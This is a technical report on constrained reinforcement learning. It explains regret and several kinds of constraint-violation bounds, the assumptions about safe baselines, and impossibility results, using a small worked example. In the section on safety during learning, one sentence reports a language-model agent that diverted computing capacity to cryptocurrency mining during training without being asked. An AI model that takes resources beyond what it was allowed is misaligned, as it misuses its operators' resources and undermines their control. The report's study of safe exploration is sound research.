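# Regret and violation bounds for learning in unknown constrained environments

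## The learning problem, its measures and a small example

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the learner, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and shifts towards those that brought high rewards. In constrained reinforcement learning, each action also has a cost, which the learner must keep below a limit without knowing its actions' rewards or costs beforehand. Regret and violation bounds are theorems about how such a learner performs while it is still learning. Regret is the reward it loses compared with someone who knew the environment from the start and kept to the limit. Violation is how far its cost exceeds the limit. There is a trade-off between the two because the learner mostly finds out an action's cost by taking it.

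### Why safety during learning is a separate demand

Training can pass through many unsafe policies (rules for choosing actions) before it reaches a safe one. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts training by flailing at random and could hit someone working nearby. Good performance after training would not undo the injury. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called this problem "safe exploration" and listed it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, asked for agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as normal operation.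 *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a real case in which a language-model agent diverted computing capacity to cryptocurrency mining during reinforcement learning, though no prompt had asked for it.

Constraint violations during training matter little when all training happens in a simulator. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world as problems involving people became too complex to simulate, and they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Their test protocol separately measures the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. The third measure is useful because two algorithms can produce final policies with the same reward and cost but incur very different costs during training.

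A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event. Ray and colleagues object that the designer can't tell from a safety requirement, before running the algorithm, which penalty will meet it. They add that even a penalty that makes the final policy safe doesn't ensure that earlier policies are safe. With a limit, the designer of a self-driving car chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm sets the penalty.

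Critics reply that someone still has to write down the cost function, and can get it wrong just as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a reward does. The theorems take the cost signal as given, so they hold whether or not the conjecture is right, but they do not account for any harm that has not been assigned a cost.

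### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces to Eitan Altman's work in 1999. In the episodic version, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, all starting from the same state. At every step it sees which of S states it is in and picks one of A actions. Action a in state s at step h brings a random reward with mean r_h(s,a) and a random cost with mean c_h(s,a), both between 0 and 1. The learner then moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a).

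The learner knows the states, the actions, H and the cost limit b, but not r, c or P. It observes rewards and costs only for the actions it takes.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. V_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π, and V_c(π) is the expected total cost. A policy is feasible if V_c(π) ≤ b, and π* is the feasible policy with the highest V_r. Some CMDPs have several costs, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet every limit.

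The limit applies to expected cost, so with b = 0.5, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in four episodes out of ten and 0 in the rest is feasible. Kushwaha and colleagues also discuss constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot where one breach can ruin the hardware. A bound on expected cost does not guarantee that these constraints hold.

The most useful tool for this model is the occupancy measure, the table of probabilities q_h(s,a) that a learner following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. For each step the entries add up to 1, so the whole table adds up to H. Reward and cost are both linear in it:

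V_r(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a) and V_c(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) · c_h(s,a),

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, prove this in three lines. The expected total is the sum of the expected amounts at each step, and the expected amount at one step is the mean for each state and action, weighted by the probability of that pair. The table also determines the policy: dividing q_h(s,a) by the total probability of being in s at step h gives the probability of a there. (A state that the policy never reaches can have any rule at all.)

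Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so they are easy to calculate for a mixture of two policies. If a learner tosses a fair coin before the episode and then follows either policy A or policy B throughout, its occupancy measure, expected reward and expected cost are the averages of those of A and B. Tossing a new coin at every step generally gives different results, because the learner can then reach states that neither A nor B would reach alone.

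### A running example, and why the best policy may randomise

The smallest interesting CMDP has one state, one step and two actions. Let the limit be b = 0.5. A cautious action has mean reward 0.3 and mean cost 0.3, and a risky action has mean reward 0.8 and mean cost 0.7. Each play returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost, both between 0 and 1, with these means. The occupancy measure is the pair of probabilities with which the learner plays the two actions.

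| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Feasible at b = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Always risky | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| Each half the time | 0.55 | 0.5 | Yes, exactly at the limit |

If the learner plays the risky action with probability p, its reward is 0.3 + 0.5p and its cost is 0.3 + 0.4p. Reward rises with p, and the cost reaches the limit at p = 0.5, so the best feasible policy plays each action half the time and earns 0.55. A learner that had to commit to one action would have to choose the cautious one, and would earn 0.25 less per episode.

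Without a cost limit, a decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, which can be found by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. Efroni and colleagues point out that this backward induction can fail under a constraint. Whether the policy can take a high-cost action in one state depends on the costs it incurs in all the others, so planners use linear programming over occupancy measures instead. Geometrically, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at the corners, and a linear reward is highest at some corner. The cost limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, partway between two corners, where the policy is randomised. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomisation in connection with several constraints, but in the example a single constraint is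 enough to require it.

### Regret and the Õ notation

If the learner plays policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R_K = Σ [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

In the running example, a learner that always plays the cautious action has regret 0.25K. This growth is linear, which means the learner never improves. The usual aim is regret of order √K. At K = 10,000, that is 100 times some constant, or a hundredth of the constant per episode, and this average keeps falling as K grows.

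This is the signed form of regret, and a single episode can contribute a negative amount. An episode of the risky action earns 0.8, so it lowers the regret by 0.25 while exceeding the cost limit by 0.2. A learner that alternates between the cautious and the risky action has zero regret after every even number of episodes, and its violations also cancel if they are counted with their signs. This learner and π* both play the risky action about half the time, but they differ under the model, which evaluates each episode's policy by its expected cost before the action is drawn. The policy π* has expected cost 0.5 in every episode, whereas the alternating learner has 0.3 in one episode and 0.7 in the next. If every π_k is feasible, no episode can earn more than π* in expectation, and the negative terms disappear.

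Regret bounds leave out factors considered unimportant. O(√K) means at most a constant times √K, and Ω(√K) means at least a constant times √K. The tilde in Õ(√K) means that logarithmic factors are also dropped, so √(K ln K) is Õ(√K). At K = 10,000, the dropped factor √(ln K) is about 3, which matters to anyone who needs an actual number. Comparison tables often drop S, A and H too and keep only K and the margins.

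### Two margins

The difficulty of learning safely depends on how much room there is below the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes the room the learner knows about from the room that exists.

Suppose the learner starts out with a baseline policy and a number β < b such that the baseline's expected cost is at most β. The baseline margin is d = b − β. The Slater margin is the most room that any policy has:

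ρ = max over all policies π of [b − V_c(π)].

With several constraints, both definitions use the tightest one. The learner knows d but generally not ρ, and 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ H. An episode's total cost can be as high as H, so a margin of 0.2 is large when H = 1 and tiny when H = 100. Zuo and Stradi therefore divide margins by H before comparing them with results for bandits, which are problems with a single step and a single state.

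In the running example, the baseline is the cautious action, and the learner knows that its cost is 0.3. No policy has a lower cost, so d = ρ = 0.2. The two margins can easily differ. If the learner knew only that the cautious action's cost is at most 0.45, d would be 0.05 and ρ would still be 0.2. If there were a third action, doing nothing, whose reward and cost were zero but unknown to the learner, ρ would be 0.5 and d would still be 0.2.

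The baseline margin determines how often the learner can play the risky action at first. Before it has any data on that action, the learner must allow for the possibility that it costs 1. Playing the risky action with probability p, and the baseline otherwise, could then cost 0.3 + 0.7p, which stays within the limit up to p = 2/7, or about 0.29. If the baseline cost β were 0.45 instead, p could be at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and the learner would collect data on the risky action less than a third as fast.

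The papers use different notation from this report. Zuo and Stradi write T for the number of episodes, L for the number of steps and α for the limit, and they minimise losses where others maximise rewards. Efroni and colleagues also minimise losses, and their ρ does not denote the Slater margin.

### Confidence intervals, optimism and pessimism

After n plays of an action the learner can average the costs it saw, which gives an estimate ĉ of the true mean c. For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error: with probability at least 1 − δ,

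|ĉ − c| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The right-hand side is the confidence radius. At δ = 0.05 it is about 1.36/√n, which gives 0.136 after 100 plays and 0.068 after 400, so halving the radius takes four times as many plays. The number of plays needed to tell an action's cost from the limit therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, apart from logarithms and a smaller term; *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) gives the general form. For the risky action the gap is 0.2. If the interval contains the true cost, it is sure to lie wholly above the limit once its radius is below 0.1, which takes 185 plays. A gap of 0.05 would take about sixteen times as many.

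A learner needs its intervals to hold for every action throughout the run, so it uses a much smaller δ, which is one source of the logarithms that Õ hides. The exact radius varies from text to text. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses √(2 ln t / n) in round t, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 ln t / (2n)), but both include the factor 1/√n. When H is larger than 1, the learner also keeps a confidence set for the transition probabilities P.

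Optimism means planning with the most favourable values in an interval, so high rewards and low costs. Pessimism about costs means planning with the highest cost in the interval. Suppose the learner has played the risky action 100 times, estimates its cost at exactly 0.7, and knows everything else about the example. The interval for the risky action's cost runs from 0.564 to 0.836. An optimistic planner uses 0.564 and plays the action with probability 0.76. It earns 0.68 per episode, but its true cost is 0.60, which is over the limit. A pessimistic planner uses 0.836 and plays the action with probability 0.37. Its true cost is 0.45 and it earns 0.49, which is 0.06 less than π*. After 10,000 plays, the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, both much closer to 0.5.

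An optimistic learner never rules out π*, because every truly feasible policy looks feasible at the lowest plausible costs. But it keeps trying whatever might turn out well, and Amodei and colleagues observed that exploration methods of this kind make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. A purely pessimistic learner without data has nothing it may play unless someone gives it a baseline, because every interval runs from 0 to 1 and no action in the example is provably within the limit.

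S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), which Zuo and Stradi analyse, combines optimistic and pessimistic cost estimates. The learner uses the optimistic estimates to pick a promising policy. It then calculates that policy's total cost with the pessimistic estimates and mixes in enough of the baseline to bring this total down to the limit.

### Where the √K comes from

The rate √K appears in nearly every theorem on this subject, and a bandit with A actions and no cost limit is enough to show why. UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, plays the action whose reward interval has the highest upper end. The radius of each interval is C/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been played and C contains the logarithmic factors. We assume that every interval contains the action's true mean reward.

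If UCB1 plays action a, the upper end for a is at least the upper end for the best action, which is at least the best action's true mean. The true mean of a is at most two radii below its upper end, so this episode's regret is at most 2C/√n, where n is the number of earlier plays of a.

If the learner plays action a in N_a episodes, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N_a is at most 2√N_a. (For N_a = 100, the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20.) Action a therefore contributes at most 4C√N_a to the total regret, plus at most 1 for its first play. The counts N_a add up to K, so the sum of their square roots is at most √(AK), which it reaches when every count is K/A. Summing over the A actions gives a total regret of at most 4C√(AK) + A, which is Õ(√(AK)) once K exceeds A.

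In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. *TS-UCB* (2020) cites a lower bound of Ω(√(AK)). Audibert and Bubeck removed the remaining logarithmic factor in 2010, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*.

The summing step also applies to costs. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020), which studies bandits that consume a limited budget, points out that such sums depend only on the confidence radii, not on the algorithm that chooses the actions. A learner that plans with optimistic costs underestimates the true cost of an action by at most two radii each time it plays that action. Summing these errors in the same way bounds its total overshoot by Õ(√(AK)), so in the running example the average overshoot per episode shrinks towards zero, though many individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

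## Choosing how violations are counted

Whether a theorem rules out many unsafe episodes depends on its definition of violation. Two papers can both prove a violation bound of order √K but give very different guarantees.

### Four measures, from weakest to strongest

Let x_k = V_c(π_k) − b, the amount by which the policy in episode k exceeds the limit in expectation. It is negative when the policy stays below the limit. Let [x]₊ equal x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

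Signed violation adds up the excesses with their signs:

Σ x_k, summed over k = 1, …, K.

Positive violation drops the negative terms before adding:

Σ [x_k]₊, summed over k = 1, …, K.

Zero violation is a demand on every episode at once:

with probability at least 1 − δ, x_k ≤ 0 for every k = 1, …, K.

A step limit applies to single decisions. It requires c_h(s,a) ≤ τ for every state and action that the learner visits, where τ is a limit per step. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, allow breaches of such a limit during learning and measure them by the step-wise violation

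Σ_k Σ_h [c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) − τ]₊,

where s_h^k and a_h^k are the state and action at step h of episode k.

Efroni and colleagues introduced the distinction between the signed and the positive sum for CMDPs, warning that the signed sum allows "error cancellations". They bounded positive violation for their linear-programming algorithms, but only signed violation for those that use Lagrange multipliers. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, had already addressed such cancellations by replacing the signed sum with a clipped one in online convex optimisation, where a learner chooses a point each round before seeing that round's loss.

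Since x ≤ [x]₊ for any number x, signed violation is never larger than positive violation, so any bound on positive violation also bounds signed violation. Zero violation is equivalent to a positive violation of exactly 0 with high probability, because a sum of the non-negative terms [x_k]₊ is 0 exactly when every term is 0.

A limit τ on the mean cost of each step implies zero violation of the total budget b if τ ≤ b/H. If a policy can only reach states and actions whose mean cost is at most τ, its expected total cost, Σ q_h(s,a) · c_h(s,a), is at most τ times the sum of the occupancy measure q. That sum is H, so the expected total cost is at most τH ≤ b. With a larger τ the implication fails, because an episode can meet the limit at every step and still exceed b in total.

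As the examples below show, a bound on signed violation does not bound positive violation, and a learner with zero violation can still break a step limit. It can also be hard to tell from the notation which measure a paper uses. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reports [Σ x_k]₊ in its experiments. Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in the sum before the positive part is taken, so this is signed violation with a floor at zero.

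Regret has the same two versions. Strong regret counts only the episodes that fall short of the best feasible policy:

Σ [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)]₊, summed over k = 1, …, K.

### The alternating learner

In the running example, one learner plays the cautious action in odd episodes and the risky one in even episodes, so over K = 1,000 episodes it plays each 500 times. The cautious episodes have x_k = −0.2 and the risky ones x_k = +0.2, so the signed violation is 0 and the positive violation is 0.2 × 500 = 100. The learner earns 0.25 less than π* in each cautious episode and 0.25 more in each risky one, so its signed regret is 0 and its strong regret is 0.25 × 500 = 125.

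This learner scores perfectly on both signed measures, even though half its episodes are unsafe and it never improves. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports such swings in simulations of standard multiplier methods. A later section explains what causes them and how to prevent them.

The share of unsafe episodes can be much higher than half. A learner could play the risky action with probability 0.55 for ten episodes, play the cautious action in the eleventh, and repeat this cycle. Each of the first ten episodes has an expected cost of 0.52, which is 0.02 over the limit, and the eleventh is 0.2 under it. Signed violation therefore returns to 0 at the end of each cycle, even though ten of every eleven episodes are over the limit.

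Strong regret need not be a separate demand if positive violation is already small. The reason is that a policy can only beat π* by exceeding the limit, and the gain is at most proportional to the excess. To see this, take a policy π that exceeds the limit by x, and a policy π_s that stays ρ below it. Before the episode, toss a biased coin that selects π with probability ρ/(ρ + x) and π_s otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly b, so it can't earn more than π*. Rearranging gives

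V_r(π) − V_r(π*) ≤ x · (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_s)) / ρ.

In the example, π_s is the cautious action and the factor multiplying x is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so strong regret is at most signed regret plus 1.25 times positive violation. For the alternating learner, this bound is 0 + 1.25 × 100 = 125, which equals its strong regret. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for bandits, with the factor 1/ρ. That factor would be 5 in the example, so the bound is valid but loose.

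Müller and colleagues consider a compromise that counts violations without cancellation but lets rewards cancel across episodes, since a user may not mind an episode that earns extra reward. They still prefer strong regret for both, and give the example of an operator who pays out no more than a policy that satisfies the constraints could have earned, which makes extra reward from unsafe episodes worthless.

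### Expected cost and realised harm

Suppose the learner instead tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two actions. Over 1,000 episodes it plays each about 500 times, as the alternating learner does. But its policy in every episode is π*, so its positive violation and strong regret are both 0.

| Learner, K = 1,000 | Expected total cost | Signed violation | Positive violation | Step-wise violation, τ = 0.5 | Signed regret | Strong regret |
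|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 300 | −200 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Always risky | 700 | 200 | 200 | 200 | −250 | 0 |
| Alternating | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| Fair coin each episode | 500 | 0 | 0 | about 100 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the cost is 1 if someone is hurt and 0 otherwise. The alternating learner and the coin-tossing learner then each hurt about 500 people, and their injury records would look much the same. Their positive violations differ because positive violation is calculated from the risk before the coin is tossed. This can be reasonable if every episode is a different patient, since the alternating learner exposes every second patient to a risk of 0.7, while the coin-tossing learner exposes each patient to a risk of 0.5. But the difference doesn't mean fewer injuries, and even a theorem that guarantees zero violation allows about 500 injuries here.

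The simplest remedy is to choose the cost and the limit so that the expected cost is the quantity of interest. If the cost is 1 for each visit to an unsafe state, the expected cost is the expected number of such visits. The probability of at least one visit can't be higher than that number, so a limit of b = 0.01 keeps it to 1% or less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on the same idea. The limit can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters an unsafe region typically stays there for ten steps, a limit of 0.01 expected visits holds the probability of entering to about 0.001, and the learner gives up reward to be safer than a 1% target requires.

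A step limit applies to the action the learner actually took. With τ = 0.5, the coin-tossing learner incurs a violation of 0.2 each time the coin selects the risky action, or about 100 in total. The step limit also changes the problem, because π* now breaches it. The best policy under the step limit always plays the cautious action and earns 0.3 instead of 0.55. Pandit and colleagues note that, in general, clipping each action's cost before averaging gives at least as large a violation as clipping the policy's average cost. They treat the per-action version as a different, more pessimistic constraint.

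Even the step-wise measure uses mean costs, so the always-cautious learner has a step-wise violation of 0 and still hurts about 300 people. To limit the harm that actually occurs, a constraint must apply to the random costs themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires that total damage in an episode stay within a budget with probability one. The learner must then remember how much damage it has already done. In the paper's example, going left brings both reward and damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left until it has used up the budget and then goes right. Without that memory, the only feasible policy goes right at once and earns the least. Wachi and colleagues show that the remaining budget also turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step. Since costs are never negative, the total stays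 within the budget exactly when each step's cost is no more than what is left.

Requiring a limit to hold with probability one can leave few or no acceptable policies, and can make an optimal one hard to find. In the injury version of the example, no policy can guarantee a realised cost below 0.5, because the cautious action sometimes hurts someone too. If the two actions always cost exactly 0.3 and 0.7, only the cautious action meets the limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a limit on accumulated cost that must hold at every moment, and proves that finding an optimal policy under it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. It also proves that policies optimal under an expected-cost limit can violate this stricter limit by arbitrarily large amounts, so a regret theorem for expected costs is no evidence about the worst episode.

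### How many episodes can be unsafe

A violation bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode tends to zero. For signed violation, average expected cost then ends up at or below the limit. This does not usefully restrict the share of unsafe episodes, since the learner in the earlier example was unsafe in ten of every eleven.

For positive violation there is a ceiling, which Müller and colleagues derive by counting. Each episode that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the sum. If the sum is at most V, there can be no more than V/ε such episodes. (With several constraints, the usual definition takes the largest of the separate sums, and the count can be higher by a factor of the number of constraints.)

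Suppose a theorem bounds the positive violation over K episodes by V = 2√K. After 10,000 episodes V is 200, so at most 2,000 episodes, or 20%, exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. After a million episodes the share is at most 2%. For an excess of 0.01, the bound at 10,000 episodes is 20,000, which is uninformative because it is larger than the number of episodes. A learner that exceeds the limit by 1/√K in every episode is never feasible, yet its positive violation is only √K.

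The user can remove these small excesses by running the algorithm with a tighter limit, b − ε. Any episode that breaks the true limit then exceeds the tighter one by more than ε, so the same count applies to all unsafe episodes. With V of order √K, Müller and colleagues' method sets ε at about K^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at K = 10,000. In the running example, the learner would aim for a cost of 0.4 and get a reward of 0.425, which is 0.125 less per episode than π*. This loss raises total regret to order K^(3/4). The tighter limit also halves the Slater margin in this example, which may worsen the constants in the bound.

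A bound's exponent matters as much as whether the bound is sublinear. Halving the guaranteed maximum share of unsafe episodes takes four times as many episodes under a bound of order √K, but about 16,000 times as many under Müller and colleagues' bound of order K^(13/14). *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves a bound on positive violation that is constant up to logarithmic factors, with strong regret of order K^(5/6). The share of episodes that exceed the limit by at least a given ε then falls almost as fast as 1/K.

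A zero-violation guarantee brings the share to 0, except in the fraction δ of runs where it may fail. It requires some prior knowledge of a safe policy, such as a baseline. Guarantees about the policy returned after learning involve a similar choice between relaxed and strict feasibility.

### Which harms can be averaged

*Distributed Constrained Online Learning* (Paternain, Lee and colleagues, 2019) treats signed sums as appropriate for quantities that can be stored, such as energy. If a building uses less electricity than planned on Monday and more on Tuesday, only the monthly total matters, so penalizing Tuesday alone would be pointless.

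The signed violation still has to be summed over the same period as the budget. A learner that plays the cautious action 500 times and then the risky one 500 times never has a positive cumulative signed violation, because its early underuse offsets its later overuse. If the energy budget resets each month, unused energy from January can't make up for overuse in December, so a signed bound over the whole year doesn't ensure that December stays within budget. Making each month one episode solves this, since the limit then applies to the expected monthly total.

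An overdose is different because a low dose the next day doesn't reverse the damage. Kushwaha and colleagues list drug administration and radiation therapy among the applications that need a dose limit at every step. Zuo, Wang and He give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can cause irreversible harm. Positive violation is a better measure than signed violation for these cases, but it still counts one excess of 0.5 the same as fifty excesses of 0.01. Yuan and Lamperski's measure, Σ [x_k]₊², gives large breaches more weight. The single excess contributes 0.25, and the fifty small ones contribute 0.005 in total. But squaring doesn't help with a policy that gives a lethal dose on a coin toss, because x_k is still an expectation. For such a drug, the limit has to apply to each dose given, or the cost has to be 1 for any toxic dose, with b set to the probability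 of a toxic dose that a doctor would accept.

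## Settling what must be known before learning starts

Some violation guarantees require only that a suitable policy exists, but zero violation requires the learner to know a safe policy before the first episode.

### Why zero violation needs a known safe policy

Suppose the learner has never tried either of two actions, A and B, and the limit is b = 0.5. In World 1, A has mean cost 0.3 and B has mean cost 0.8. In World 2, the costs are swapped. The learner knows all of this except which world it is in.

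If the learner plays A with probability p in the first episode, its expected cost is 0.8 − 0.5p in World 1 and 0.3 + 0.5p in World 2. The cost is within the limit in World 1 only if p is at least 0.6, and in World 2 only if p is at most 0.4. No p meets both conditions, so every first policy is unsafe in at least one world. Choosing p at random doesn't help, because the chances of meeting each condition add up to at most 1. In at least one world, the first episode is therefore unsafe with probability at least a half.

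The numbers matter a little. If the unsafe action had a cost of 0.7, as in the running example, choosing an action by flipping a fair coin would have an expected cost of exactly 0.5 in both worlds, so the learner would know a safe policy in advance.

Knowing a policy whose cost exactly equals the limit is generally not enough either. Suppose the limit is 0.5, a baseline has reward 0.3 and a known cost of 0.5, and an untried action has reward 0.8. The untried action costs 1 in one world and 0.3 in another. In the first world, playing it with any positive probability breaks the limit, so a learner that is safe there must always play the baseline. The baseline's data can't distinguish the two worlds, so the learner also always plays it in the second world, where it incurs regret of 0.5 in every episode.

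Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, prove the corresponding result for decision problems shaped like game trees. In general, any algorithm that meets the limit in every round with high probability has linear regret. Sublinear regret is possible if the learner knows a strategy strictly below the limit, and regret falls as that strategy's margin grows.

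*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a more general condition. Suppose the best action is not among those the learner knows to be safe, and even perfect knowledge of the known safe actions' costs would not prove any other action safe. Then every safe algorithm loses at least a fixed amount per round. An assumption about how the costs of different actions are related can avoid this loss. For example, if similar actions have similar costs, measuring one action can show that its neighbours are safe.

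### What each assumption does in the proofs

The weakest assumption is that some feasible policy exists. Without it there is no π* to compare with. If b were 0.2 in the running example, every episode would exceed the limit by at least 0.1. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) assumes only this and proves regret and positive violation of order √K. Its algorithm, SV-OPS, chooses among the policies that look feasible at optimistic costs. The regret proof uses the fact that π* is one of these policies as long as the confidence intervals hold. The violation bound comes from the intervals shrinking.

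Slater's condition is the stronger assumption that some policy has expected cost strictly below the limit, so that ρ > 0. Its main use is to bound the Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price. The learner pays λ for each unit of expected cost above b and receives λ for each unit below it. At the optimal price λ*, no policy can net more than V_r(π*). A policy π_s that stays ρ below the limit nets V_r(π_s) + λ*ρ, and therefore

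λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_s)) / ρ ≤ H/ρ.

In the running example, the first bound is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which is the exact value of λ*. If the limit is lowered to 0.3, only the cautious action is feasible and ρ = 0. Every value of the multiplier from 1.25 upwards is then optimal, and this argument no longer bounds it. Such limits are not unusual, since Slater's condition fails whenever a designer sets the limit at the lowest achievable cost or writes an equality as two opposite inequalities.

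Under Slater's condition, the learner can also search for a safe policy. It may break the limit during the search, but the number of episodes needed does not grow with K. Positive violation can therefore be constant in K, although the constant may be large. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues prove a bound for this case that grows as 1/ρ⁴, which is 625 at ρ = 0.2 before other factors.

Some methods also require the value of ρ, or a positive lower bound on it, because they cap the multiplier at H/ρ. An underestimate of ρ only loosens the cap, but an overestimate can put the cap below λ*, and the penalty may then be too weak. With a cap of 1 in the running example, the risky action would still be worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 more than the cautious one after the penalty, so the learner would keep playing it.

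Knowing ρ does not make zero violation possible. In the two worlds above, the learner knew that one action lay 0.2 below the limit but not which one.

Zero violation with sublinear regret therefore depends on a known policy with a known margin. S-OPS, the mixing algorithm from the first section, originally required the baseline's exact expected cost. Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound β on that cost. An upper bound is enough because the algorithm uses the baseline's cost only to check that a mixture stays within the limit, and a mixture that passes the check at cost β also passes at any lower cost.

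In practice, the baseline's exact expected cost is rarely available, but an upper bound can come from old records. Suppose an operator has run the baseline n times and seen an average cost of 0.3. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives the upper bound β = 0.3 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and in the first episode the learner may play an untested policy with probability d/(H − β).

| Earlier runs of the baseline | Cost bound β at δ = 0.05 | Margin d | Untested share in the first episode |
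|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.501 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 0.422 | 0.078 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.339 | 0.161 | 24% |
| Exact cost known | 0.3 | 0.2 | 29% |

The 5% chance that β is too low adds to the guarantee's failure probability. The records must also come from the environment where the learner will act. If the baseline's true cost there is 0.45 but the learner relies on β = 0.3, its first mixture with the risky action has a cost of 0.52, and the zero-violation guarantee fails immediately.

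Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. That is plausible for an advertising budget, where not bidding spends nothing, but much less so for a car on a motorway or a patient who needs a drug. In those cases, somebody has to establish separately that the baseline is safe.

### When the constraints change over time

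So far, each episode's costs have come from the same unknown distribution. Researchers call such constraints stochastic. Adversarial constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, even in response to what the learner has done.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) that no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation in this case, even when violation is signed. Their proof uses a game with two actions, here called spend and save. In each round an opponent sets a low or high penalty for spending, and the learner must keep its average penalty at or below 0.

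| | Cheap round | Costly round |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Save | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The opponent plays costly rounds until the learner has spent in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then plays cheap rounds until the numbers of costly and cheap rounds are equal, and repeats the cycle.

If a learner's share of spending always stays above three quarters, the costly rounds never end. The learner's average penalty then stays above 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so its violation grows linearly.

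Suppose instead that the share reaches three quarters after 500 rounds, with 375 spends and 125 saves. The opponent then plays 500 cheap rounds, and the learner spends in all of them. Its total reward is 375 − 125 + 500 = 750. Always spending would have earned 1,000, which is 250 more, and was feasible in hindsight because its penalties would have cancelled exactly. In general, the costly phase of a cycle ends with a spending share of at most 3/4, and the cheap phase at most doubles the number of rounds. The share at the end of every cycle is therefore at most 7/8, and the learner is behind by at least an eighth of the rounds played.

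The difficulty is that the comparator may accumulate a large violation in rounds where the constraints are hard to satisfy, because easier rounds happen to follow and offset it. A learner that did the same would have no assurance that easier rounds would follow. Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith (2022), in *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning*, prove that the impossibility remains even if the learner sees each round's reward and constraint functions before it acts.

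Changing rewards alone do not cause the problem. Mannor and colleagues show that a learner can attain the best feasible reward in hindsight if the penalty depends only on its own action. This is why S-OPS and SV-OPS can allow adversarial rewards as long as the costs are stochastic.

#### Weaker comparators

One response, used in *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019), is to compare the learner with a weaker comparator, which must meet the budget over shorter windows of time. In the game above, windows of 100 rounds rule out always spending, because it overspends by 100 in the first window.

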